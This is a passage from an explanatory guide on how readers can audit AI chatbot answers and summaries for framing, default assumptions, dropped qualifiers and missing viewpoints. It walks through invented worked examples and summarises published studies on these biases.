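| Rent control reduces the supply of homes, although it may help some existing tenants. | The drawback is a flat statement. The benefit has two hedges. Neither has a source. |
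| If your lease is ending, check your credit score, compare nearby apartments and offer to sign for longer in exchange for a smaller increase. | "Apartments" and "credit score" suggest the United States. The advice suits someone who could afford to move and hasn't yet agreed to the increase. |
| Some cities limit increases, so it might be worth checking your local rules. | The one fact that could cancel the increase comes last, behind a "might". |

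The answer mentions landlords when describing their rising costs but not when describing rent increases. The hedged claims are those about the benefits of rent control and the legal limit, the two points most helpful to a tenant. The opening claim about supply and demand has no support, though the rest of the explanation depends on it. The American setting is a default, and the treatment of landlords is framing. There may also be an omission, because the answer doesn't explain how to challenge an unlawful increase.

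Here is a second invented answer, built from the same facts:

> Some cities limit rent increases, so you could first check whether your landlord was allowed to charge this much. Landlords raised rents on new leases by 9% the year before last and 6% last year, more than 15% in all, according to their own association. Wages grew only 4% last year. In some buildings, landlords raised rents by more than their costs, and tenants' groups call this profiteering. Owners' property taxes and insurance premiums did go up, and demand for housing has outpaced supply. Rent control helps some existing tenants, although it may reduce the supply of homes. If your lease is ending, you could offer to sign for longer in exchange for a smaller increase, compare nearby apartments and check your credit score.

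The first answer describes rent increases as slowing from 9% to 6%, while the second combines them into a rise of about 15.5% (1.09 × 1.06 ≈ 1.155) and names landlords as the ones raising rents. In Entman's terms, the problem in the first answer is a shortage and the remedy is careful shopping. In the second, the problem is what landlords charge and the remedy is the law. A fact-checker would treat the two answers alike except on rent control, where the first hedges the benefit and the second hedges the drawback. A hedge is part of a claim, so evidence on rent control could show that one version is better than the other.

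Drafting a rival version like this is a good way to test the original framing. If the rival is easy to write and no less accurate, the original framing was one choice among several. But the exercise doesn't expose defaults. Both answers assume an American tenant and use figures for new leases, and someone who compared only these two wouldn't notice either default.

### Which country the answer assumes

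Several audits have measured which place a chatbot assumes when the prompt doesn't name one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* tested four American models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-Chat. The 60 prompts were short phrases that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", and each was used in both English and Mandarin Chinese. The researchers sent every prompt with no added system prompt, with a system prompt asking a "helpful assistant" to answer directly and concisely, and with a system prompt demanding a single answer. An annotator then recorded the country assumed in each of the 2,520 responses, without knowing which model had written it.

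| System prompt | English prompts answered for the US | Chinese prompts answered for China |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| "Helpful assistant" | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

(The first two rows average the study's separate figures for American and Chinese models.)

Without added instructions, the models usually answered English prompts by comparing several countries or giving general principles. When they had to give one answer, three-quarters of the responses used American rules. The system prompts changed the form of the answers but didn't remove the default. In all seven models and under all three conditions, English prompts produced more American answers and fewer Chinese ones than Chinese prompts did. An unstated assumption about the country is therefore most likely to appear in a short, direct answer, but a cautious comparison doesn't show that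 the model has no default.

People seldom type bare phrases when they need help, and the researchers chose topics where the law varies by country. *WildSEEK* found an unwarranted American slant in only about 9% of answers to questions that real users had asked in English, presumably because many everyday questions have the same answer everywhere. With web search, only one of the three models tested, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, improved by more than chance would explain.

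The American default also turns up in other languages. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, put 44 questions, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", to 32 models in 12 languages. They scored each model's American bias as

B = P(observed) − P(expected),

where P(observed) is the share of responses that include the American answer, and P(expected) is the share that would include it by coincidence, because some countries have the same drinking age or phone number as the United States. In languages other than English the averages were 50% and 26%, so B was 0.24. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

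That 50% includes some fairly harmless answers. In the most common kind of American intrusion, at 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In another 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, the model gave the date of the US Constitution. In another 8.7%, the model chose an answer that fits the United States and only some of the countries that speak the language, such as 911, which is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain. The last two kinds are the ones to look for, because readers can't tell from the answer that another was possible. *LUCid* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, also found that models with no information about the user mostly gave American or Western answers without asking where the user was.

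Models also favour countries other than the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, in French, models gave too many answers for France and too few for Haiti, Congo and Mali. A reader in Haiti therefore has as much reason to be wary of a French rule as of an American one.

### What kind of user the answer assumes

An answer can also assume things about the person asking. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models will infer a user's gender, race, social status, education and location (urban or rural) from a question with no personal clues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" It gave 18 models 212 such questions and asked for a guess and a reason. The right response was to decline, so a model's score is the share of questions on which it made a definite guess.

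Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 Mini and Grok 4 made guesses about the person asking nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. The guesses leaned towards men, White people, city dwellers, and high-status, well-educated people. One guess was that the person asking about cruises was a woman, on the grounds that women plan ahead for leisure travel, and White, on the grounds that more White people take cruises. Larger models weren't consistently more cautious, but telling the models to abstain removed most guesses about gender and race.

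*DAIQ* shows that many models will guess a gender when told to, but not that they guess silently in ordinary use. To test for silent guessing, Panda and colleagues had three models answer the same questions for a man and for a woman. The models' ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the gender they had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed a man, the average distance was 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the distances were 0.89 and 0.90. The topic might also explain both the guess and the answer. If a question about childcare calls to mind a mother, the model may guess "female" and write an answer that suits mothers without either causing the other.

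*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) had GPT-4o answer questions with no information about the user, then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well each answer would suit different people. The answers best suited Westerners, people on middle or high incomes, young and middle-aged adults, and people with a basic grasp of the subject. Human ratings agreed moderately with Gemini's on age (a correlation of 0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the finding about income is the least reliable. Both models are now old, but a reader can use a similar method to find the user an answer assumes. They can think of a few people who might have asked the same question, such as a pensioner, a newcomer to the country or someone with no savings, and note who couldn't use the answer.

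### Scoring framing by machine

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, automated part of this kind of reading. Their system, FRANZ, uses LLM graders, which are language models that score the output of other models. Each grader looks for one feature of an answer:

- Cultural positioning: whether the answer speaks as a member of the community or as an outsider. On Korean weddings, "we usually give cash" is an insider's sentence and "Koreans usually give cash" an outsider's.
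- Human-like cues: nine signs that make a model sound like a person, including empathy, emotion and claims to a personal history.
- Generalizing language: claims about a whole group, often in the form of a bare plural ("Koreans value…") or a singular ("a Korean values…").
- Conversational maxims: the philosopher Paul Grice's rules that a contribution should be reliable, long enough but no longer, relevant and clear.

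FRANZ breaks framing into countable parts, as do the five axes on which OpenAI scores political bias. FRANZ doesn't check whether an answer is correct.

Pawar and colleagues ran it on answers to about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums connected with seven countries. Three small open-weight models wrote the answers: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. Most answers took an outsider's position, made no generalizations and didn't sound human. Ministral wrote as an insider most often and generalized most. Gemma followed the maxims best, though all three models tended to write overly long answers. These rankings mostly held from country to country, so the choice of model affects the tone of the answers a user gets.

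Answers that took an insider's position were also more likely to sound empathetic or emotional. Pawar and colleagues warn that this link may come partly from the grading, because the same Llama model graded both features and words like "I" and "we" count as evidence for each. When two people checked a sample, they accepted 71% of the labels for generalizing language. For relevance, one accepted 73% and the other only 51%, so the relevance results mean little. Even so, readers checking an answer can watch for a warm "we", since it can make the answer seem to come from local knowledge when it doesn't.

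### Why one reader is not enough

Readers miss assumptions they take for granted, so an American tenant has little reason to circle "credit score". *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) names the practice of ordinary users finding and investigating harmful behaviour in systems they use daily, and argues that they catch problems formal audits miss. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), about auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai'i, cites research in which a community's own evaluation found culturally specific harms that standard tests had overlooked.

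In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 45 students who tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. A student from Pakistan thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until they saw the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. About three-quarters of the students' 164 reports relied on such comparisons. The researchers then asked 84 other people whether they could understand why each reporter saw harm, and on average about 80% could. In a few cases, however, most of the checkers couldn't see a harm that the whole research team understood, so a majority vote would have rejected those reports. Deng and colleagues suspect that the reports came from members of groups with few representatives among the checkers.

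Adding readers doesn't help much if they share the same stereotypes. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations, and collected 506 cases in which the groups behaved differently. They then showed 500 Americans pairs of cases and asked which deserved review more. People shown the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement comes from the task, since two people can see the same problem in both cases and still rank them differently.

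The written explanations show that participants often saw different things in the same case. In one, the female characters were more likely than the male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, another thought it "definitely fits", and a third took it as a comment on society. Participants interpreted 31 cases in opposing ways. They tended not to object to stereotypes they believed, and a few objected to results only because they contradicted a stereotype. One participant rejected a case in which male characters called caregivers more often, saying that women are more attentive to children.

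A varied group of readers is therefore better than a large one. For the answer about rent, a tenant, a landlord and someone from another country would make a good group. Each should mark up the answer alone before they compare notes, and a mark that only one of them made should stay until someone has looked into it.

### What reading cannot show

A single answer cannot show whether a choice is typical of the model, however many people read it. In the audit of assumed countries, GPT-5.4 applied American rules to 25% of the English prompts and Gemini 3 Flash to 54%, but one answer from each could suggest that GPT-5.4 does so more often. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition of an algorithm audit as "repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output", so a close reading of one answer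 does not count as an audit under that definition.

An answer may also reflect what the product has stored about the user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, including those by users, can miss harms that arise from the way a person interacts with a personalized system. A colleague who types the same question may get a different answer, so readers who want to compare their readings of an answer need to work from the same copy.

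Readers also can't detect a missing fact that none of them knows. They need a reference list or, if the answer is a summary, the source document. From a single answer, a reader can conclude that the answer assumes American law, but would need repeated sampling to support the same claim about the model.

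## Comparing an AI summary with its source

A summary is the easiest output to check for omissions, because the original contains everything the summary leaves out. The check is still worthwhile with recent models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate summaries of the same texts by human writers and by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without telling them which was which. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries scored higher for coherence, so a summary that reads smoothly may still be missing something.

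### Claim by claim

The comparison starts with the source, since someone who reads the summary first is likely to take its contents for the main points.

1. List the source's claims, one fact per line, before reading the summary. For a long document, list only those that bear on the reason for reading it.
2. Mark each claim as kept, softened (vaguer or less certain in the summary), strengthened (broader, larger or more certain) or dropped.
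3. Go over the qualifiers, the limits of the sample and any dissent separately, and count how many survived. They are easy to miss when the main claim looks intact.
4. Check whether material from the last third of the source survived.
5. Compare the tone, looking at verbs, adjectives and quotations.
6. Read the summary against the list and mark anything that the source doesn't contain.

Material found in the last step isn't always wrong. Liu and colleagues found that human writers often add true background on purpose, while models' additions are more often invented, so each addition needs to be looked up.

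Suppose a council has published a report on a trial speed limit, and a chatbot summarizes it like this (both are invented):

> Average speeds fell from 27 to 24 mph after the council introduced a 20 mph limit on 12 residential streets. The change also cut injuries by almost half. Most residents support the limit, although buses may take slightly longer. The report recommends continuing the scheme.

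| Claim in the report, in order | Mark |
|---|---|
| The council set a 20 mph limit on 12 residential streets. | Kept |
| The trial lasted six months. | Dropped |
| Average speeds fell from 27 to 24 mph. | Kept |
| Injuries fell from nine to five. | Strengthened: "almost half" hides the small numbers, and "cut" names the limit as the cause |
| Numbers this small could have changed by chance. | Dropped |
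| Roadworks closed two of the streets for a month. | Dropped |
| Buses took 40 seconds longer on average. | Softened: "may take slightly longer" |
| Of the households that answered a survey, 58% supported the limit. | Strengthened: "most residents" |
| Only 11% of households answered. | Dropped |
| The fire service objected to the new road humps. | Dropped |
| Extending the limit to the whole town would cost £400,000. | Dropped |
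| The council's engineers want another year's trial before a decision. | Strengthened: "continuing the scheme" |

The summary keeps two claims, softens one, strengthens three and drops six. It includes all three findings in favour of the limit, two of them in a stronger form. Of the six claims that count against the limit or weaken the evidence for it, the summary softens one and drops the other five (the six months, chance, the roadworks, the response rate and the fire service).

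The summary includes, in some form, three of the report's first four claims, two of the next four and one of the last four. The position of the later claims could explain this pattern, but so could their content, because the report puts its caveats and costs near the end. The totals depend on how finely the reader divides the source into claims, so they are most useful for comparing two summaries of one document against the same list.

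### Tone and the beginning of the text

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) automated the checks on tone and position. Four models summarized 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini, were small or already old.

To measure framing, they had GPT-4o-mini label every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted a change of label as a change of framing. To measure reliance on the beginning, they cut each source into thirds and used software to score how similar the summary was to each third, from 0 to 1. A summary counted as favouring the beginning if

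similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05.

On average across the four models and two kinds of text, the label changed in 21.86% of cases, and 5.94% of summaries favoured the beginning. The rate of label changes ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B to 34.5% for Phi-3-mini, both on reviews. Complete reversals were rare. Reviews mostly went from positive to neutral, while interviews moved between negative and neutral in both directions.

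Sentiment is a poor measure of framing. An article that blames high rents on landlords and a summary that blames them on a housing shortage could both count as negative, so the measure would miss the change. It can also indicate changes where there are none. If GPT-4o-mini mislabelled 5% of texts at random, nearly 10% of faithful summaries would appear to differ in sentiment from their sources. In one of the study's examples, a tablet review mixes praise with complaints and ends with the buyer returning the tablet. The review counted as neutral and its summary as negative, although the summary correctly reports the buyer's decision.

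The position measure ignores the last third of the source, so a summary could leave out the ending without affecting the score. News also tends to open with its most important facts, which a good summary would favour. Summaries by the newer models that Liu and colleagues tested followed the order of the source more closely than human summaries did, so the source's own emphasis tends to carry over.

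Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies. These are the main results for Llama 3 8B on reviews:

| Method | Average similarity to the source | Favours the beginning | Sentiment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarize each third separately, at equal length | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness during writing | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
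| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Ask for an unbiased summary that omits no part | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

All five remedies in the table brought the summaries closer to the source overall, but they also worsened the imbalance between beginning and middle. The best result on sentiment was an improvement of only nine reviews in a thousand. Summarizing in parts is the easiest remedy to do by hand and gave the largest gain in similarity, so it is a reasonable choice for long documents, but it doesn't replace comparing the summary with the source.

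### Claims that come out stronger

A summary can preserve a finding and drop the words that limit it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the research abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

- A statement about particular people becomes one about a whole category, as when "many patients in the trial improved" becomes "patients improve".
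- The past tense becomes the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a conclusion in one of these broad forms. The table shows how many more summaries than abstracts contained one, for models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in March 2025. The last column shows the results when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
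|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | +21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to draw broad conclusions, and nobody knows why. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7, but many chat apps don't let users change the temperature.

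Human experts did better than AI models at avoiding broad conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. This difference is smaller than it may sound, because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for instance, about 68% of the models' summaries would. Press offices have more reason to exaggerate and might have done worse than the specialists.

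The count treats "surgery is associated with less cancer" as broader than "surgery was associated with less cancer". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording matters by showing findings to 432 people and two models. On a five-point scale, participants judged an unqualified present-tense claim to apply about a third of a point more widely than the past-tense version. This effect is small, and it was weaker among laypeople, who most need the warning, than among psychologists.

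A summary can also lose more important details. One trial found that dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result.

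Summaries of spoken sources can lose a different kind of qualifier. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to lose conversational hedges equivalent to "I'm not sure, but". Formal hedges increased slightly, but not enough to offset the loss.

No one seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test directly on 2026 models. In the follow-up, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified wording in 52% of runs when asked how best to report a finding. Only 6% of people did, and most preferred "this study suggests". This is a hint about how ChatGPT-5 might summarize, but choosing a wording is a different task.

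*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current models. Zyskind asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. When the questions came from newly accepted papers, the models said 43 times that an earlier paper answered the question or nearly did. In 34 of those cases, the earlier paper differed from the question in several important ways. These were answers about the literature, so they don't show how often ordinary summaries make this mistake, but they do show that current models still overstate what a source establishes.

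### Having a model do the checking

When Zyskind asked the same models to check each paper separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test with altered research questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Asking a model to check one claim at a time in a fresh session is therefore more useful than asking it to be accurate in the first request.

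Models are less dependable at noticing what a summary of a long document leaves out. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tested LLM graders on summaries of government reports averaging 27,000 words. The graders' coverage scores barely correlated with the reference ratings, with a rank correlation of at most 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLANC, an older automatic measure of how much a summary helps software fill in words removed from the source, reached 0.58. For a long report, it is safer for readers to list the source's claims themselves, or at least to work section by section, and then have the model find the sentence in the summary that matches each claim.

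### When an omission matters

Every summary omits things. The chatbot had to summarize the council's report in fewer than 50 words, so dropping six of its twelve claims is not a fault in itself. An omission is a fault if the missing claim would change the reader's decision, or if omissions fall more heavily on one group or side.

The answer to the first question depends on the reader's purpose. A resident deciding whether to support a town-wide limit would want to know that it costs £400,000 and that the fall in injuries could be due to chance. The roadworks probably wouldn't change their mind, though they might matter to a traffic engineer. The summary also fails on the second question, since nearly everything it leaves out favours the same side.

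Omissions that affect one group are harder to see, because each may look like ordinary shortening. To expose such omissions, Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, started with social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, written between 2010 and 2020, and used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the person's gender switched. Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. The models were Google's Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion), both from 2024, and BART and T5, both from 2019.

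Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma's used about 5% more words about physical health for men (15,065 against 14,391) and 8% more about mental health. "Complex" (as in "a complex medical history") appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma was also much more likely to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes…"), which takes up space that could be used to describe her condition.

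Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions, so the extra illnesses in men's summaries were mostly not inventions. The information was in both records, and Gemma had left it out for women. A care manager comparing one woman's summary with her file would see a vague phrase, but would have no reason to suspect that a man's summary would be more specific.

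Care managers use such records to decide how urgently someone needs help, though Rickman didn't test whether the summaries changed any decisions. The descriptions were also no more than 500 words long and came from a single local authority. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, which uses Rickman's study as an example, concludes from the contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 that choosing a model is a clinical decision. That is fair, but Llama 3's good result doesn't carry over to other tasks. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized Wikipedia content. Both models date from 2024 and are now old, so a care service would need to repeat the comparison on its own records with the model it uses. Rickman has published the code.

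### Keeping or neutralizing the source's framing

A summary can also be complete and still change the tone of its source. In 2002 the Japanese agency Kyodo News quoted campaign groups' fierce condemnation of an American climate plan. "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is an accurate summary, but it doesn't show how fierce the criticism was or that the journalist chose to quote it. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) tests ways to prevent this loss of moral framing, meaning wording that implies a judgement of right or wrong.

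Researchers had Llama 3 70B, Command R+ and DeepSeek R1 summarize 60 news articles with five kinds of prompt, then had people evaluate Llama's summaries. Eight media and communication experts rated how well the summaries preserved the articles' moral framing, from 1 to 5. Summaries from a plain request scored 2.83, and those from a request to preserve the moral framing scored 3.46. Summaries scored highest, at 3.96, when a second model, trained on human annotations, picked out the morally charged words to keep. Members of the public also preferred this method to a plain request, but by a much smaller margin (3.40 against 3.15).

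Quotations were one of the main things lost, falling from an average of 4.3 quoted passages in the articles to 1.2 in the plain summaries. When the prompt told Llama to list the charged words first and then keep them, the number rose to 4.0. But the experts noticed that, with this prompt, Llama sometimes added moral language to neutral passages. Someone who asks for a summary that keeps the source's framing should therefore check for added judgements as well as lost ones. Counting the charged words that remain is not an adequate check, because the count had no significant relation to the public's ratings.

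AI summaries can be less biased than their sources individually but more lopsided as a set, if the summarizer tones down one side's articles more often than the other's. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries by AI browsers were less ideologically biased than the articles they summarized. But the summaries toned down 41.2% of 835 articles favourable to the Republicans and only 22.6% of 4,203 unfavourable ones. If every toned-down article counts as neutral, unfavourable articles outnumbered favourable ones by about 5 to 1 before summarizing and 6.6 to 1 afterwards.

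Neither keeping nor removing a journalist's framing is neutral. Keeping it passes on the journalist's judgement, including any prejudice, and removing it can make a scandal look like a routine disagreement. Someone studying how a newspaper covered a story needs the framing, while someone who only wants to know what happened may be better off without it. Liscio and colleagues suggest giving readers both versions. For a contested article, a user can ask for one summary that keeps the source's charged words in quotation marks and another in plain terms, then compare them.

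## Finding the viewpoints an answer leaves out

A reader can check a summary for omissions by comparing it with its source, but most answers have no source to compare. If someone asks a chatbot "Should our city cap rents?" and gets four arguments, they can spot loaded words or odd emphasis in the text, but they can't tell from it whether a fifth argument was left out. An answer can omit an argument and still be accurate and well organized.

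Automated detectors also have trouble finding omissions. In *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), three AI agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, examined 4,121 sentences from news articles for biased wording, weak evidence and framing, then debated the unclear cases. The system missed 341 sentences that experts had labelled as biased. The researchers sorted 100 of these misses by hand and found that 46% were omissions, 32% were one-sided choices of source and 22% were subtle framing. They point out that spotting an omission takes knowledge from outside the text. The study doesn't report how many omissions the system caught, so the 46% doesn't show how often it misses them. News sentences also differ from chatbot answers, but finding what either leaves out takes outside knowledge.

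### Building the reference list

That somewhere else is a reference list, which can contain facts or, for a contested question, viewpoints. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write the list before reading the answer. Someone who has just read four arguments will tend to think of variations on them.
2. Start with the people affected. Ask who would gain, who would pay and who would have to change what they do, including people who aren't yet involved, such as those who hope to move to the city.
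3. Find organizations that oppose each other, and take each one's view from its own publications. Opponents often describe a view in its weakest form.
4. Look for a review, such as a survey of the research or a report on a public consultation, whose writers have already collected the main positions.
5. Search in at least one other language. A debate in another country may include an option that nobody at home has proposed.
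6. Match the answer against the list, and only then ask the model what it left out.

Each entry in the list of viewpoints should name a person or organization that holds the view. This keeps out positions the compiler has imagined and lets someone else check the list. When several new sources in a row add no new viewpoints, the list is probably long enough.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models represent disagreement, pair two measures:

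coverage = matched views / reference views

validity = matched views / all views given

Validity is the share of the answer's views that appear on the list. Here is an invented list for the question about rents:

| Reference view | Where the compiler found it | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap lets tenants stay in their homes. | Tenants' union | Yes |
| A cap leaves small landlords unable to pay for repairs. | Landlords' association | Yes |
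| Builders will build less unless the cap exempts new homes. | Builders' federation | Yes |
| Housing benefits would help poor tenants more than a cap. | Review by economists | Yes |
| Newcomers will find fewer vacancies, because tenants with capped rents stay put. | Students' union | No |
| A cap fails unless the city also limits evictions. | Homelessness charity | No |
| The city should build homes and let them itself. | Public housing campaign | No |
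| Tenants' and landlords' organizations should negotiate rents. | Article in Swedish | No |

The answer gives five views. Four match views on the list of eight, and the fifth, that a cap would make tenants careless with their homes, does not. Coverage is 4/8 = 0.5, and validity is 4/5 = 0.8.

The missing entries are more informative than the score. Three of the four propose an alternative or an addition to a cap, so the answer has mostly limited the debate to whether a cap is good or bad. The unmatched view also needs checking. Perhaps nobody holds it, or perhaps some landlords do and the compiler didn't find them, in which case the list is incomplete.

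Coverage alone doesn't penalize guessing, because adding a view can never reduce it. Suppose the user asks for every possible view, and the model adds fifteen more, of which two happen to match the list and thirteen have no known supporters. Coverage rises from 0.5 to 6/8 = 0.75, but validity falls from 0.8 to 6/20 = 0.3. Validity, however, doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer with a single well-supported view scores 1.0. If a model refuses to discuss a political question, coverage is zero and validity is undefined.

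Both measures depend on careful matching. Three rewordings of the landlords' point should count as one view. A vague sentence such as "a cap would affect tenants and landlords differently" resembles the first two entries on the list but states neither. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, faced this problem when training small models to cover more views. Their software pairs a statement with a reference view only if each is the other's closest match, then removes both from the pool. It also masks frequent words from the question, since two sentences about "rent" can look alike without making the same point. Someone matching by hand can do much the same by splitting the answer into separate claims and crossing off each one once it is matched.

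### The range of reasonable views

A complete list of opinions would be endless, so whoever compiles a list needs a rule for what to include. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose including reasonable answers. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question is its Overton window, a term borrowed from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting all the reasonable answers to a question.

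Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which someone can conclusively verify or nearly everyone accepts. Overton pluralism is meant for questions without an established answer. Applying it to a settled question, or counting too many answers as reasonable, produces false balance.

One proposed way to find the window of viewpoints is to survey people, group similar answers, and then poll again to drop any group below a minimum level of support. Researchers must choose both the threshold and the population to survey. For example, a view held by 2% of a country might be held by most of the people a policy would affect.

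### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a test called OvertonBench, or OP-Bench. They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and were also representative by political party. The test has 60 questions, 15 about political issues such as tariffs and 45 about values in areas such as work, religion and family. Each participant took three questions, which works out at about 60 people per question, and did three things for each:

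- wrote a short statement of their own view;
- read answers from eight models and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully);
- voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what the viewpoints were. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they judged from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups differ but overlap. On the political questions, the number of groups ranged from three, on transgender rights, to 19, on firing government workers.

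A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. Its score is the average coverage over all the questions:

score = (1/n) × Σ (viewpoints covered on question i / viewpoints on question i).

A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the size of its group, which can change the result a great deal. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered only two of 13 viewpoints (15%), but those two groups contained 82% of the participants.

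| Answers | Viewpoints count equally | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Best of all eight models' answers for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical answer that covers one viewpoint (in the weighted column, the most common one) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

An answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored higher than seven of the eight models on the weighted measure. The models missed common views as well as rare ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. Apart from Gemma's low scores and DeepSeek V3's high weighted score, the differences between models could be due to chance. All eight models date from late 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have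 since replaced them.

The equal-weight score also has a weakness, because it counts one person's view as much as a large group's. On universal basic income, one of the six groups held 1.7% of the participants, or about one person, so a model can lose a sixth of its score on the question by failing to satisfy that person. Someone who lists every opinion found online faces the same problem. A sensible compromise is to count all the views equally but note beside each one roughly how many people hold it and how much they have at stake.

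### Being mentioned and feeling represented

OvertonBench requires an answer to do more than mention a viewpoint. If an answer about rents includes the sentence "Landlords, of course, claim that a cap would hurt them", a reader with a checklist might count the landlords' view as covered. A landlord might disagree, because the sentence leaves out the point about repairs and treats the claim as predictable. On gun control, participants fell into six groups, and seven of the eight models satisfied none of them. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, satisfied two groups, which together included about two-thirds of the participants.

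A high rating can also be misleading. Someone may feel fully represented by an answer that simply agrees with them, even if it misdescribes everyone else's views. People who hold the same view also disagree about whether an answer represents it.

A neutral tone also doesn't show that an answer covers many viewpoints. A vague middle position can seem fair to both parties without stating a view that anyone actually holds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores on political questions with another study's ratings of political slant. The models with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but this is weak evidence because the comparison included only seven models.

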